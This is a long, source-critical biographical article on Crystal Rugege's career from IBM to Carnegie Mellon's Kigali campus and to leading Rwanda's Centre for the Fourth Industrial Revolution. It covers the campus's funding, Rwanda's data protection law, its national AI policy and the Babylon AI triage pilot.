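# Crystal Rugege: career path to leading Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

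## Education and software work at IBM, to 2009

Crystal Rugege is managing director of Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), an organisation in Kigali that drafts and tests policy for artificial intelligence and other new technologies. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation hosts the centre in partnership with the World Economic Forum. Rugege trained as a computer scientist and worked at a software company and a university before moving into technology policy.

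In outline, the career runs as follows:

- **Before 2009:** a bachelor's degree in computer science, about seven years at IBM in California, then a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.
- **2009 to 2020:** eleven years on Carnegie Mellon's staff, planning and then helping to run its campus in Kigali, where Rugege moved in 2011.
- **2020 onwards:** the founding and leadership of C4IR Rwanda, which had its formal launch on 31 March 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Crystal Rugege*, a profile page with a 2026 copyright line, still has her as managing director.

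Nearly everything on record about Rugege's career comes from her or from organisations that employed her, invited her to speak or put her on a board. The fullest account is Rugege and Signé's *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa* (2024), an interview that Landry Signé recorded for a podcast of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Other sources include a staff profile from Carnegie Mellon, a newspaper interview, and short biographies such as The Africa Soft Power Project's *Crystal Rugege*, which covers IBM, Carnegie Mellon and the centre in a few sentences. Agreement among such biographies is weaker confirmation than it looks, since event organisers usually print what the speaker's office sends them.

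Profiles of Rugege also go out of date and contain errors. I&M Bank's *Our Board* page still describes Rugege, a director of I&M Bank Rwanda since November 2017, as working for Carnegie Mellon, a job she left in 2020. The page has been updated since then, as it includes a director who joined in August 2025. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, quotes Rugege as saying that the Rwandan government first approached Carnegie Mellon in 2017, "prior to me coming on board", but by then she had worked there for eight years. The year was almost certainly 2007, when, as she told Signé, a conference in Kigali set the plan in motion. These errors don't cast much doubt on the broad sequence of her jobs, but a single date from a single profile deserves some caution.

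### The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Forum's network

"Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for the economic change driven by AI, robotics, biotechnology and connected devices. People who use the phrase usually identify the first revolution as steam power, the second as electricity and mass production, and the third as electronics and computing. The fourth is supposed to differ from the third because computing is no longer confined to computers. Signé, whose book on the subject has a foreword by the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, describes a merging of the digital, biological and physical worlds and growing use of AI, cloud computing, robotics and the "Internet of Things" (everyday objects and machines that send and receive data).

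In practice, "Fourth Industrial Revolution" refers to a group of technologies that are spreading faster than governments can write rules for them. The World Economic Forum built a network of centres to work on that problem. Whether these technologies belong to a new revolution or to a late stage of the computer revolution is a matter of taste and has little bearing on Rugege's career.

The World Economic Forum opened the first Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in 2017, and centres in Japan and India followed soon after. The Forum's *Three new centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution announced* (2025) describes the network as a platform where the public and private sectors work together to get the most social benefit from new technologies at the least risk. Its *C4IR Rwanda* describes the Rwandan centre's job as the "co-design, testing and refinement of governance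 protocols and policy frameworks". A centre of this kind brings officials, companies and other interested parties together to draft rules for a technology, such as who may use certain data and on what conditions, then tries the draft out and revises it.

Some centres do work other than making rules. The World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* lists the digitalising of public services in Serbia and digital skills training for thousands of people in Azerbaijan, as well as work on national frameworks for quantum technology in Saudi Arabia. An outsider can therefore infer fairly little from the shared name about what any one centre does.

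The network has also kept growing, so accounts of its size differ. In October 2024 Signé introduced Rugege's centre as one of 20, and a few minutes later Rugege put the number at 19 and said hers was the only one in Africa. By June 2026 the Forum counted 24 centres in 18 countries. Five had joined in 2024–2025, which would account for most or all of the increase.

The Forum calls the national centres independent, which probably means that it does not run them from Geneva. Rwanda's centre can hardly be independent of the state, because the Forum names the ICT ministry as its host institution and describes the centre as a collaboration between the ministry and the Forum. Consistent with this reading, Rugege told Signé that the partnership was "loosely defined", partly so that each centre could operate in a way that suited its country and follow national priorities.

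The Forum supplies the centre's name, its general purpose and a set of sister centres abroad, while Rwanda's government largely chooses the problems it works on. Rugege has to reconcile the Forum's purpose with the government's choices, and she has a small team to do it. The Forum lists six staff, including Rugege, a head of AI and a strategy lead.

### Computer science and IBM

Rugege earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Grambling State University, a historically Black public university in Louisiana. I&M Bank's description of its directors lists the degree without a year.

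It is unclear where Rugege was born. *Rugege's Vision Now a Reality* (Saavedra, 2018), a profile in Carnegie Mellon's community newsletter, says that she joined the university hoping to bring it to "her native Rwanda", but also quotes her calling herself "a first generation American of Rwandan origin". The two descriptions may not conflict, since some people use "first-generation American" for an immigrant who becomes a citizen, and others use it for the first child of a family born in the United States. Like Saavedra, BusinessDay assumed that Rwanda was her native country when it put the words "returning home" above her reasons for moving to Kigali. It is safer to follow her own wording and describe her as an American of Rwandan origin.

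She went straight from university to IBM. Africa Tech Summit's *Crystal Rugege*, a speaker profile from her Carnegie Mellon years, lists seven years at IBM's Silicon Valley Lab, a software development site in San Jose, California, best known for the company's database products. She worked there as a software engineer on business intelligence systems for banks and retailers. I&M Bank says she also worked as a technology consultant, providing such systems to IBM's customers.

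Business intelligence software turns the records a company already keeps into answers its managers can use. In a chain of shops, for example, the till records the product, shop, time and price of each item scanned. The system behind the till has to process one sale after another very quickly, and it is poorly suited to answering questions such as whether umbrellas sold better last autumn in the shops that discounted them. Business intelligence software therefore copies the records, often overnight, into a separate database called a data warehouse. It cleans them up in the process, since two shops may have used different codes for the same umbrella. It then arranges them so that a manager can add up sales by product, region or week without asking a programmer for new code each time, and presents the totals as reports and charts.

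A bank can use the same tools on accounts, loans and card payments. A manager might want to know which branches have a rising share of late repayments, or which customers hold a mortgage but no savings account. The difficult part in either business tends to be the middle stage, converting records from systems not designed to work together into a form that allows a fair comparison.

In the Brookings interview, Rugege does not connect this work to her later concern with data policy, although a bank's data warehouse holds a great deal of personal information. She gives the IBM years two sentences, saying where she worked and that it was an exciting time to be at the centre of technological innovation. Africa Tech Summit and I&M Bank name no product or client, so it is unclear how senior she became, or how much of her job was programming and how much was work with customers. She had, however,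 built software for large organisations before she moved into policy.

### Dating the early years

I&M Bank names both of Rugege's degrees and Saavedra names the master's, but neither gives a graduation year. They and Africa Tech Summit also give no start or end date for her IBM job. Rough dates can be inferred from what Rugege has said elsewhere.

She told BusinessDay that Carnegie Mellon was her first job after the master's, and that she spent two and a half years on the plan for the Rwandan campus before moving to Kigali in December 2011. So she started in about the middle of 2009, which matches the year Saavedra gives, and finished the master's in 2009 or not long before. She wrote a student paper in 2008, so she was already a graduate student at some point that year. If she left IBM to study, as her account to Signé suggests, she had left by 2008 at the latest, and seven years before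 that is 2001.

Rugege probably started at IBM in 2001 or a little earlier, and earned her bachelor's degree at about the same time. This is consistent with her telling Signé in October 2024 that she had started at IBM "over 20 years ago". The estimate assumes that the seven years were a full seven and that she did not keep the job while she studied. Either assumption could be off by a year or so.

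### The master's degree and the 2008 paper

Rugege told Signé that she left IBM because she "felt compelled to do something more impactful" with her life. She did not know exactly what that would be, and said that such a moment is usually a good time to go back to school. She did not mention being unhappy with the work itself. She was speaking some sixteen years later, when she knew how things had turned out, and people tend to remember their careers as more direct than they were.

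Rugege earned a master's in information systems and management at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, which teaches both public policy and information systems. She describes her focus there as the place where technology, policy, business and society meet. The degree was a sensible choice for a software engineer who wanted more social effect but had not settled on a cause, because it built on what she already knew and put her among people studying how governments make decisions.

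A paper that Rugege wrote as a graduate student in 2008 ended with a short author note, which said that after graduating she intended to focus her career on "using technology for sustainable development in Africa". She repeated the note to Signé in the Brookings interview, because Bruce Krogh, a former boss, had come across the paper and emailed her that week. The note amused her, and she said she thought she was still on track 16 years later.

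She did not give the paper's title or subject, and the note's wording comes from her reading or recalling it on air. It is still better evidence of what she wanted in 2008 than her memory alone would have been in 2024. It also shows that her wish became less vague: whatever she was unsure of when she left IBM, by some point in 2008 she had a continent and a purpose in mind and was willing to write both down. The note, as she repeated it, mentions neither Rwanda nor education, the focus of her next eleven years.

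If she finished the degree around the middle of 2009, as the dates above suggest, her final semester was that spring, after she had written the note. She told BusinessDay that Carnegie Mellon's dean of engineering approached her during her final semester about a campus the university was discussing with the government of Rwanda. She would therefore already have had the idea of working on technology in Africa when the dean offered her a job that matched it.

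## Building Carnegie Mellon's campus in Rwanda, 2009 to 2020

The campus that the dean of engineering described to Rugege grew out of the Connect Africa Summit, which brought more than 1,000 people from 54 countries to Kigali on 29 and 30 October 2007. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, organised it with the African Union, the World Bank and others, mainly to raise money for internet and mobile phone networks. ITU News' *Connect Africa Summit* (2007) puts the financing announced there at about $55 billion, most of it private.

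The summit also produced a goal on skills. Osiakwan sent colleagues the text two days after the summit closed, in *Five Goals of Connect Africa* (2007). Under this goal, each sub-region of Africa was to set up a network of centres of excellence in information and communications technology (ICT) by 2015. Rugege remembers this as a call for five centres. The text does not include that number, but the African Union divides the continent into five regions, so the two versions probably mean the same thing.

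Rwanda's government invited Carnegie Mellon to run a regional centre, which suited Vision 2020, its existing plan to build a knowledge-based economy by 2020. The idea apparently dates from 2007. The Pitt News' *Carnegie Mellon to open school in Rwanda* reports that officials began talks with the university in 2008, which is plausible because the summit ended only two months before that year began.

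When the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay asked why the campus was in Rwanda and not Nigeria, Rugege said that Rwanda had the "first mover advantage" and that Nigeria's government had never approached the university. All of Carnegie Mellon's international partnerships, she said, began with an invitation. Bruce Krogh, the campus's first director, gave the same account in Times Higher Education's *Cash boost renews questions over Carnegie Mellon Rwanda mission* (2022): "CMU did not choose Rwanda; Rwanda chose CMU."

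I find this answer convincing but incomplete, because the invitation also came with an offer to pay, and few African governments have offered a foreign university that much. Rugege added that Carnegie Mellon recruited in Nigeria almost every year, and that any expansion into other countries would build on the Kigali campus rather than copy it.

### From a one-page memorandum to a first class

Rugege joined the university's staff in 2009 as a programme coordinator. She told Signé that she started with a one-page memorandum of understanding between the government and the university, which provided for a centre of excellence. Her employers expected her to refine the idea and then carry it out.

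Over the next two and a half years she co-wrote the white paper that became the framework for a ten-year partnership. Saavedra also credits her with leading the negotiations with the Rwandan government. That is a large claim for a programme coordinator, and it comes from her employer's newsletter. She may well have run the talks from week to week, but a university's dean and president would normally have to approve a deal of this size. No account of her career includes the names of her co-authors or the Rwandan negotiators.

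The agreement became public in September 2011, when Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, travelled to Pittsburgh for a signing ceremony with Carnegie Mellon's president, Jared Cohon. The university's *Carnegie Mellon To Partner With Rwandan Government* (2011) named Krogh as director and Michel Bezy as associate director, and gave targets of about 40 students for the first class and about 150 in total by 2017. Rugege moved to Kigali that December.

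The first class, in August 2012, fell well short of 40. Krogh remembers 24 students, 23 of them Rwandan and one Kenyan, while Rugege remembers "about 22". She may be thinking of the number who finished, because Engineering News' *US university graduates first students from Rwanda campus* reported 22 graduates at the first ceremony, in July 2014.

The students studied in part of an office block called Telecom House. In *Graduate Education in Rwanda via Pittsburgh*, DePaul describes how network engineers built and tested the equipment in Pittsburgh, waited out customs delays, then flew to Kigali to install it with the local IT manager, Johnson Nkurunziza. After the campus opened, the engineers discovered that no cable route connected its fourth-floor rooms to the data centre on the first floor, so the internet provider's workers had to drill through the walls.

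By 2018 Rugege was director of strategy. She dealt with government officials, looked for companies and charities willing to support the campus, and planned its growth. Africa Tech Summit says she had led the campus's business operations since 2012 and that the university raised more than $12 million "under her leadership", which doesn't make clear how much of the money she brought in herself.

### The same degree, at a different price

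The university called the campus CMU-Rwanda at first and later CMU-Africa. The campus opened with a master's in information technology and soon added one in electrical and computer engineering. The university's main promise was that a degree from Kigali would be the same as one from Pittsburgh. Admission standards were the same, and Rugege told BusinessDay that Pittsburgh kept control of hiring, student recruitment and the award of degrees. The government had a say in which subjects the campus taught, but she said the university had full academic and operational autonomy.

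When Carnegie Mellon announced the campus in 2011, Philip Altbach, a scholar of higher education at Boston College, told Inside Higher Ed that he doubted the university could keep sending its own professors to Rwanda. Without them, he warned, the campus could become a "second-tier copy". The university responded by employing full-time faculty who lived in Kigali. It is hard to judge from outside whether they taught as well as the faculty in Pittsburgh, though some graduates went on to doctorates at universities such as Oxford.

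In her BusinessDay interview from about late 2019, Rugege said the fee in Rwanda was around $40,000, the same as in Pittsburgh. About 80% of African students had full scholarships, and the other 20% had partial ones. But Times Higher Education's *Carnegie Mellon sees Africa growth as wise investment* (2019) reported that the Rwandan government was in effect covering tuition of about $16,000 a year per student, which made the course free for Rwandans and cheaper for other East Africans.

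These may be a list price and a discounted price for the same course. The university has since published both. For 2024–25, CMU-Africa's *Financial aid* lists tuition, before any scholarship, of $16,000 for African students and $57,435 for everyone else. "The same tuition as Pittsburgh" therefore no longer describes what the university charges most of its students in Kigali.

### Who paid for it

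Rwanda paid for most of the first decade. The government agreed to give the university $95 million over ten years and paid the last instalment in March 2022. It also financed the permanent campus, which opened in 2019 and cost about $10 million. The New Times' *The dream that was CMU-Africa* instead attributes the campus funding to the African Development Bank. Both accounts can be right, because PC Tech Magazine's *Rwanda African Development Bank pledges more support for ICT centre* (2011) reported that the bank had lent the government $13 million to build and equip the centre.

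An average of $9.5 million a year is a large subsidy for a school that had 130 students in 2018. If the instalments were even, it came to about $73,000 per student that year. Fees could not have covered this, since even $40,000 from every student would have raised only $5.2 million, and almost none of them could pay anything close to that. With 300 students, the subsidy would have been about $32,000 each, so slow enrolment growth kept the amount per student much higher.

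In 2018 David Himbara, a former adviser to Kagame who became a critic in exile, complained that enrolment had missed the projections the government was counting on to end its subsidy. James Garrett, by then Carnegie Mellon's provost, declined to discuss budget figures. He described the campus as an investment rather than aid, and expected it to reach 300 students within five to ten years.

Relying on the Rwandan state also drew political criticism. In 2011 a coalition of human rights groups urged Carnegie Mellon to withdraw, arguing that the campus would lend respectability to an oppressive government, and rival groups of protesters gathered when Kagame visited Pittsburgh. Rwanda's government denied violating human rights. University leaders said then and later that their purpose was to educate students. Government relations were a major part of Rugege's job, but the dispute doesn't come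 up in her BusinessDay interview.

The other large funder was the Mastercard Foundation, a charity that works on education and jobs for young Africans. It began paying for scholarships in 2016. Mastercard Foundation's *Carnegie Mellon University Africa (CMU-Africa)* lists $10.8 million for 125 scholars and two smaller grants, for a total of $12.2 million. That is close to the "more than $12 million" in Rugege's speaker profile, so most of the money raised in her time probably came from this one donor, though the match could be a coincidence.

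In September 2022, two years after Rugege left, the Mastercard Foundation committed $275.7 million. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and Mastercard Foundation Partner to Drive Youth-Led Digital Transformation in Africa* (2022) lists $175 million for an endowment for the campus and $100.7 million for a new centre. If the endowment is invested and a typical 4% to 5% of its value is spent each year, it would provide $7 million to $9 million a year, nearly as much as Rwanda used to pay. The campus is therefore far more secure than it was in 2019, although it has replaced one dominant funder with another.

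### Students and graduates

Enrolment grew slowly until the end of the decade and then quickly. One reason may be that the university had planned to leave Telecom House in late 2016 but didn't move until 2019, to premises designed for about 300 students. It filled them sooner than Garrett expected. TribLive reported roughly 300 students in October 2022, double the number two years earlier. JBHE's *Conrad Tucker Has Been Named Director of Carnegie Mellon University in Africa* (2023) gives the fullest recent count.

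| Date | Students | Graduates to date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 24 | 0 | Times Higher Education |
| July 2014 | not given | 22 | Engineering News |
| September 2018 | 130 | 145 | Saavedra |
| July 2019 | about 150 | nearly 200 | Times Higher Education |
| October 2022 | roughly 300 | not given | TribLive |
| December 2023 | over 300 | more than 550 | JBHE |
| October 2024 | not given | nearly 600 | Rugege and Signé |

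Rugege's figure of nearly 600 alumni, from about 30 African countries, was probably a little low, because another class had graduated that May. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-Africa Graduates Charged To Lead with Purpose, Integrity and Innovation* covers the twelfth ceremony, in May 2025, but doesn't give a new total. The campus has about 300 students on two-year degrees, so each class should add well over 100 alumni, and my guess is that the total had passed 800 by late 2026. The campus now offers a third degree, in engineering artificial intelligence.

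The graduates seem to do well. The Mastercard Foundation put employment within a year of graduation at close to 90% in 2022. Rugege said in about 2019 that 10% of graduates went on to doctorates, 10% were in start-ups and 80% worked in Africa, and that around 30% of those in work went straight into leadership positions. Mayanja's university report from June 2019, *CMU Africa Celebrates Sixth Graduation*, gives a slightly lower figure of 75% for alumni working in Africa.

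### Does a small class justify the cost?

Rugege told BusinessDay that the programme was small but argued that its effect was large. She said research by the International Labour Organisation, the UN's labour agency, shows that educating one highly skilled engineer leads to 20 to 30 additional jobs in the local economy. The idea is that an engineer helps a firm grow, the firm hires other people, and all of them spend their wages nearby.

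If the multiplier is correct, the roughly 200 people who had graduated by mid-2019 would have generated 4,000 to 6,000 jobs. Rwanda had by then paid perhaps $70 million, or about $350,000 per graduate. That is $14,000 per job if each graduate generated 25 jobs, which might be a reasonable price, but $175,000 per job if each generated two. The whole case depends on the multiplier, and she did not name the study it came from.

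The true figure is probably much lower. Rugege herself said the effect would be smaller in an economy the size of Rwanda's. The students were also strong candidates who mostly had technical degrees already, and many would have found skilled work without a master's, so only the difference it made should count. And Rwanda paid for the campus, while many of the jobs, if they appeared, were in Kenya, Nigeria or elsewhere.

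A better, though more modest, argument for the campus is that it gives Rwandans less reason to leave. Cohon pointed out in 2011 that those who studied abroad often did not come back. Rugege told BusinessDay that alumni had founded 15 start-ups, and told Signé that some had become her colleagues in leading Rwanda's ICT sector. In a small country, a few dozen well-trained people in ministries and companies can make a real difference. That is a sensible reason to run a small programme, but it doesn't show that this one was worth $95 million. The university has not published a comparison with cheaper options, such as strengthening Rwanda's own universities.

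### Rugege's share of the credit

Rugege turned a page of intentions into a plan for the campus, negotiated with officials, and then spent eight years in Kigali maintaining the support of the government and donors. Signé was generous in introducing her as having "led the establishment and growth" of the campus. The government had the idea and paid for it. Pradeep Khosla, the dean of engineering until after the launch, and his successor Garrett oversaw it from Pittsburgh, and Krogh ran it for its first six years. But Rugege worked on it from the planning stage until 2020, longer than Krogh was director.

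For this work, Carnegie Mellon's College of Engineering gave Rugege its Inspirational Leadership Award in 2017, and the Next Einstein Forum, a platform for African science, gave her its Women in STEM Leadership Award in 2018. The 2018 award is stronger evidence of outside recognition, since Carnegie Mellon was her employer.

Rugege left in 2020. *Gbemi Disu Named Executive Director of Carnegie Mellon University in Africa* (Stokes, 2021) describes Disu's appointment, which took effect in February 2021. The job included managing relations with government, companies and foundations, much of what Rugege had done as director of strategy.

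## Founding Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, 2020 to 2023

Rugege left Carnegie Mellon for an organisation that was still mostly a plan. On 24 January 2020, at its annual meeting in Davos, the World Economic Forum announced that Rwanda, Turkey and Brazil would open new centres in its network. In its press release, *More than 20 Governance Protocols Created or Piloted to Accelerate Impact* (2020), the Forum classed them as "affiliate centres", which host governments operate. The Forum itself led the centres in China, India and Japan.

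Rwanda had already worked with the network on drones. Its drone rules were "performance based", which usually means the regulator sets a level of safety and lets the operator show how it will meet it. The rules helped a national delivery service expand. Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, later told The New Times that the centre would do systematically what Rwanda had done once with the drone policy that let the delivery company Zipline start there.

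The month of Rugege's appointment is not public, but what she told Signé about the centre's first tasks suggests it was in the middle of 2020. The ministry knew her from Carnegie Mellon's campus, so it may have asked her directly, but there is no public account of an approach, an advertisement or a selection panel.

President Kagame opened the centre on 31 March 2022, more than two years after the signing. The pandemic probably explains much of the gap. By then the centre had already worked on a data protection law, a draft AI policy and a trial of AI in health care. Ingabire called it a "do-tank" rather than a think-tank. One of its early projects was with Insightiv, a start-up whose software reads medical scans. The centre helped the company and Rwanda's public health agency test the software and agree terms for sharing the necessary data.

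*Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (World Economic Forum, 2022) described the centre as the Forum's first in Africa. But the Forum's own list from January 2020 already included a South African affiliate, which *Rwanda joins the WEF C4IR Network as the first African country* (Etike, 2022) dates to 2019. At the ceremony, the Forum's president, Børge Brende, made the narrower claim that the centre was the first "to be formally launched in Africa".

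### The "intrapreneur" comparison

When Signé asked how Carnegie Mellon had prepared her for the new post, Rugege said she had mainly learned how to become an "intrapreneur", someone who builds a new venture inside an existing organisation, with its name and backing but within its limits. She had begun both jobs with little more than a loose agreement. Each time, she said, she had to build an institution from scratch, giving it the "DNA" of its parent while keeping it true to Rwanda's culture and national agenda.

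The two jobs began in similar ways, but the comparison is weaker for what followed. The campus offered a set degree from Pittsburgh, and anyone could count its graduates. The centre mostly produces advice, which the government can take or ignore. Many people also contribute to laws and policies, so it is much harder to say what the centre achieved.

### The data protection law

One of the minister's first requests was for the centre to review a draft law on personal data. Rugege says drafting began in mid-2019, after Rwanda ratified the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection. The *Law relating to the protection of personal data and privacy* (2021), published in Rwanda's Official Gazette, gives the ratification date as 18 September 2019, so drafting began either slightly later than she says or before ratification.

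Rugege said the centre found that people had very different ideas of how the law would affect banks, telecoms companies, small firms and cloud providers, many of them based abroad. It consulted these groups and helped the ministry combine their views. Rugege thought comparing the draft with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data law, was not enough because Rwanda's economy and society are so different. She asked how easily a very small business could comply, and what consent means when part of the population is not digitally literate.

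The Chamber of Deputies adopted the law on 12 August 2021, and the government published it on 15 October. Firms had two years to comply. The final text addresses some of her concerns more fully than others.

The law accepts oral, written or electronic consent, but only if the person first learns the consequences of agreeing. A clinic could therefore read its terms aloud to a patient who can't use a screen. If a consent form covers other matters, it must set them out in an official language that the person understands. The GDPR also accepts oral consent, and Rwanda's definition follows the European one almost word for word, so Rwanda's law helpfully clarifies the European rule without changing it. The New Times reported that companies must be able to prove they sought consent, which is hard to do without a recording when the consent is spoken.

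Small firms got help complying with Rwanda's personal data protection law, but no general exemption. Ghislaine Kayigi of the National Cyber Security Authority, which enforces the law, explained in Mwai's *Why personal data protection law was necessary in Rwanda* that any organisation processing personal data must first register with the authority. She promised a compliance guide and advice during the two-year transition. The GDPR has no general registration duty, so a small Rwandan business has more to do on this point than a European one. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover.

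**Foreign cloud providers.** Firms must store personal data in Rwanda unless they hold a registration certificate that allows storage abroad (DLA Piper, *Data Protection in Rwanda*). The law also covers companies with no presence in the country (Hogan Lovells, *Key features of the new Rwandan data protection law*), and these companies must name a representative (PwC, *Data protection alert*). In June 2026, PwC's *Why Data Protection in Rwanda Goes Beyond Registration* identified transfers abroad as the area where most organisations fall short.

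The storage rule, which keeps data in Rwanda by default and allows exceptions by certificate, is hard to reconcile with what the centre wanted. When the law passed, Rugege said that strong data rules should "enable cross-border data flows". The World Economic Forum's *Rwanda digital transformation* presents Rwanda as an exception to the worldwide trend of restricting the movement of data, but the rule looks much more like an example of that trend.

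The law's most distinctive provision lets a person use a will to give an heir full or partial rights over data that a company still holds. allAfrica's *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors* (2026) cites this as proof that the law is "not merely a copy" of the GDPR. That is true, but the provision has nothing to do with small firms, digital literacy or the cloud. On most other points, PwC accurately describes the law as largely informed by the GDPR.

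### The National AI Policy

Rugege told Signé that the government took a different approach to AI, seeking a policy that would encourage innovation. The centre's main task was to work out which parts of the economy had the most to gain. With the consultancy McKinsey, it developed more than 30 use cases (specific jobs that AI might do) in nine sectors. Rugege said these made the policy "less theoretical" and more useful to officials and investors.

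The published text only partly matches this account. *The National AI Policy*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, has 14 recommendations and lists five flagship sectors, not nine: health care, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture. It doesn't name McKinsey. Its plan for the following years includes a market study to forecast AI's economic impact and find the applications that would produce it, which sounds very like the work Rugege said had informed the policy. Most likely, the McKinsey project overlapped with the drafting and did more to shape what came afterwards. Rugege was speaking more than a year later and may have conflated the two stages.

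Rugege also said that "strong governance instruments are not really appropriate" for AI in Rwanda, because few organisations there used it and the government did not yet know enough about how it would affect the country. She still wanted guardrails to make AI safe, inclusive and responsible by design. This fits her view of the data law. A strict AI law written in 2023 would have relied heavily on foreign models, and small firms would have paid to comply with rules for problems they might never cause.

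However, low average use is a poor measure of risk, because a single system in a public service can affect millions of people even when most companies use no AI. Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British digital health company Babylon, had over 2.6 million registered patients when it introduced an AI tool. It is also often best to set conditions early, before anyone knows exactly which ones will matter. Once ministries depend on a product and have signed long contracts, new rules become more expensive and suppliers have more reason to resist them.

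The policy calls for starting with lighter controls and revising them. The utilities regulator, RURA, wrote ethical guidelines, which it is supposed to update every three years. It is also meant to run "sandboxes", controlled trials in which a company can test a system against the guidelines. A Responsible AI Office in the ministry would coordinate the work, and regulators would receive training.

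These measures would help the government learn, but they are mostly advisory, and the policy sets no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. The data protection law does give people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or other significant consequences for them, with exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that other laws authorise. But this right doesn't obviously cover a program that advises a nurse, because a human makes the final decision. Rugege's argument is therefore a reasonable case against a general AI law in 2023, but it is much weaker for health care, where a large system was already in use.

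### The Babylon triage pilot

Babylon had offered consultations by phone in Rwanda since 2016. According to the business school INSEAD, the company adapted the service to basic mobile phones because few patients had smartphones, then added AI to its call centres and to public health centres. The tool triaged patients, sorting them by urgency and the care they needed. It prompted the nurse with questions, collected the patient's symptoms and gave information to help the nurse choose the next step.

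The World Economic Forum had written a set of principles for governing medical chatbots, called RESET, and piloted them on Babylon's tool with Rugege's centre in November 2021. HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) lists the principles, which include safety, efficacy, explainability, data protection, human agency and accountability. The Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* calls this approach "soft governance", a way for countries to adopt medical AI quickly and responsibly when their laws lag behind.

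The results consisted of questions to Babylon and the company's answers. Such answers can show whether a company has thought about who is accountable for a mistake, but not how often the tool misses a dangerous illness. Measuring that would require comparing its advice with the judgement of independent doctors, or following up the patients.

At the launch the Forum said that the pilot had adopted the framework "to handle over 4,000 daily medical consultations". That figure appears to cover Babylon's entire Rwandan service, not just the patients the AI assessed. Babylon gave "up to 4,000" as the service's daily total, and INSEAD put its average at 4,200. The number of calls that involved the AI tool is not public. The whole service probably handled 4,000 a day only at its busiest. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* reported 3.5 million consultations since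 2018, which works out at a little over 2,000 per working day.

The service ended soon after the pilot. A deal to rescue Babylon collapsed in August 2023, and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reported that the Rwandan arm, Babyl, was winding down with 2.8 million users, about a fifth of the population. Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, said at the time that it was still operating. But *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Humuza, 2026) records that the service halted in September 2023 and that its system was under redesign. The service had reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities. There is no public sign that the triage tool has returned.

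Humuza attributes the end of the service to problems including weak links with health centres, slow service and patients' difficulties with technology. These were real complaints from a study of 192 people. But the researchers finished their interviews in January 2023, seven months before the parent company failed, so the interviews can't show what ended the service. The timing suggests that Babylon's finances were decisive. ICTworks, a website about technology in development, concludes that foreign ownership left the Rwandan service exposed to corporate decisions in London. The RESET principles as HTN lists them did not cover this risk. A test of whether a national health service can safely rely on a private AI tool should probably cover what happens if the company goes bankrupt.

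### Did the centre play a "leading role"?

The Forum claimed at the launch that the centre had played a "leading role" in developing the data protection law and had co-designed the AI policy. Accounts of the law vary a good deal. In an October 2021 statement, *Rwanda passes new law protecting personal data*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation credited the Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA), the state's IT agency, with starting the consultation.

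| Account | Who led | The centre's part |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation | RISA began the consultation | Supported it |
| The New Times | RISA and the centre together | Joint leader |
| Mwai, interviewing Kayigi | The ICT ministry | Brought in international law firms |
| World Economic Forum, at the launch | No other body named | "Leading role" |
| World Economic Forum, on data policy | RISA | Collaborated |
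| Rugege and Signé | The ministry asked for a review | Led several consultations and combined the results |

The dates also count against the larger claim. The ministry says the consultation began in January 2020, the month of the Davos announcement and probably some months before the centre was at work, so the centre joined a process already under way. Before the law passed, the centre's project lead, Alain Ndayishimiye, was quite modest about its role. In Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Inside Rwanda's Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the centre claims only a role in the drafting.

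The centre's most concrete contribution was giving the government access to outside expertise. The government got advice through the centre from Covington, an international law firm, and the Forum's network brought in specialists and officials from Bahrain, which had recently written a similar law. Microsoft, Google and Rwandan financial firms also commented on the draft. Rugege's account, in which the centre gathered other people's views and helped the ministry use them, fits this evidence better than the Forum's does.

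The ministry and RURA developed the AI policy with support from the centre, a programme of the German development agency GIZ, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. More than 120 people took part in workshops. The World Economic Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy* says the centre had a "key role", which is a fair description if the other two supporters also had one.

The policy gave the centre a larger role in the work that followed. The centre has sole or shared responsibility for well over a dozen of the more than 70 planned activities, including rules for data sharing, an annual index of the country's readiness for AI and plans to help businesses adopt AI. It has no role in the activities on ethical guidelines. Nearly all of those went to RURA, which is therefore mainly responsible for the guardrails that Rugege called for.

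## From policy to AI projects, and Rugege's present roles, 2024 to 2026

The centre's first strategy covered three years from 2020 and dealt mainly with laws and policies. In 2024 the centre launched a five-year strategy with much more practical work. Rugege described the new strategy to Signé that October.

The first aim was an AI innovation lab to pilot publicly beneficial tools in health, agriculture and the conference industry, one of the fastest-growing industries in Rwanda. The lab would need data, so the centre and the ICT ministry were arranging for other ministries to share theirs. The second aim was talent. Rugege had met African AI specialists at Google, Microsoft and leading universities who wanted to work on problems in the communities they came from. The centre planned a platform where they could sign up to mentor people in Africa or, more importantly in her view, join them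 in research and business ventures. The third aim was a stronger African voice in global AI governance.

### Rugege's case for an African voice

Rugege said that Africa was often underrepresented in forums on AI governance, even though its growing population would make it "the world's future digital workforce". She also said that Africa has a third of the natural resources that the global AI supply chain needs, and cited an estimate that AI could add 1.2 trillion (presumably dollars) to Africa's economy by 2030. She didn't name a source for either figure.

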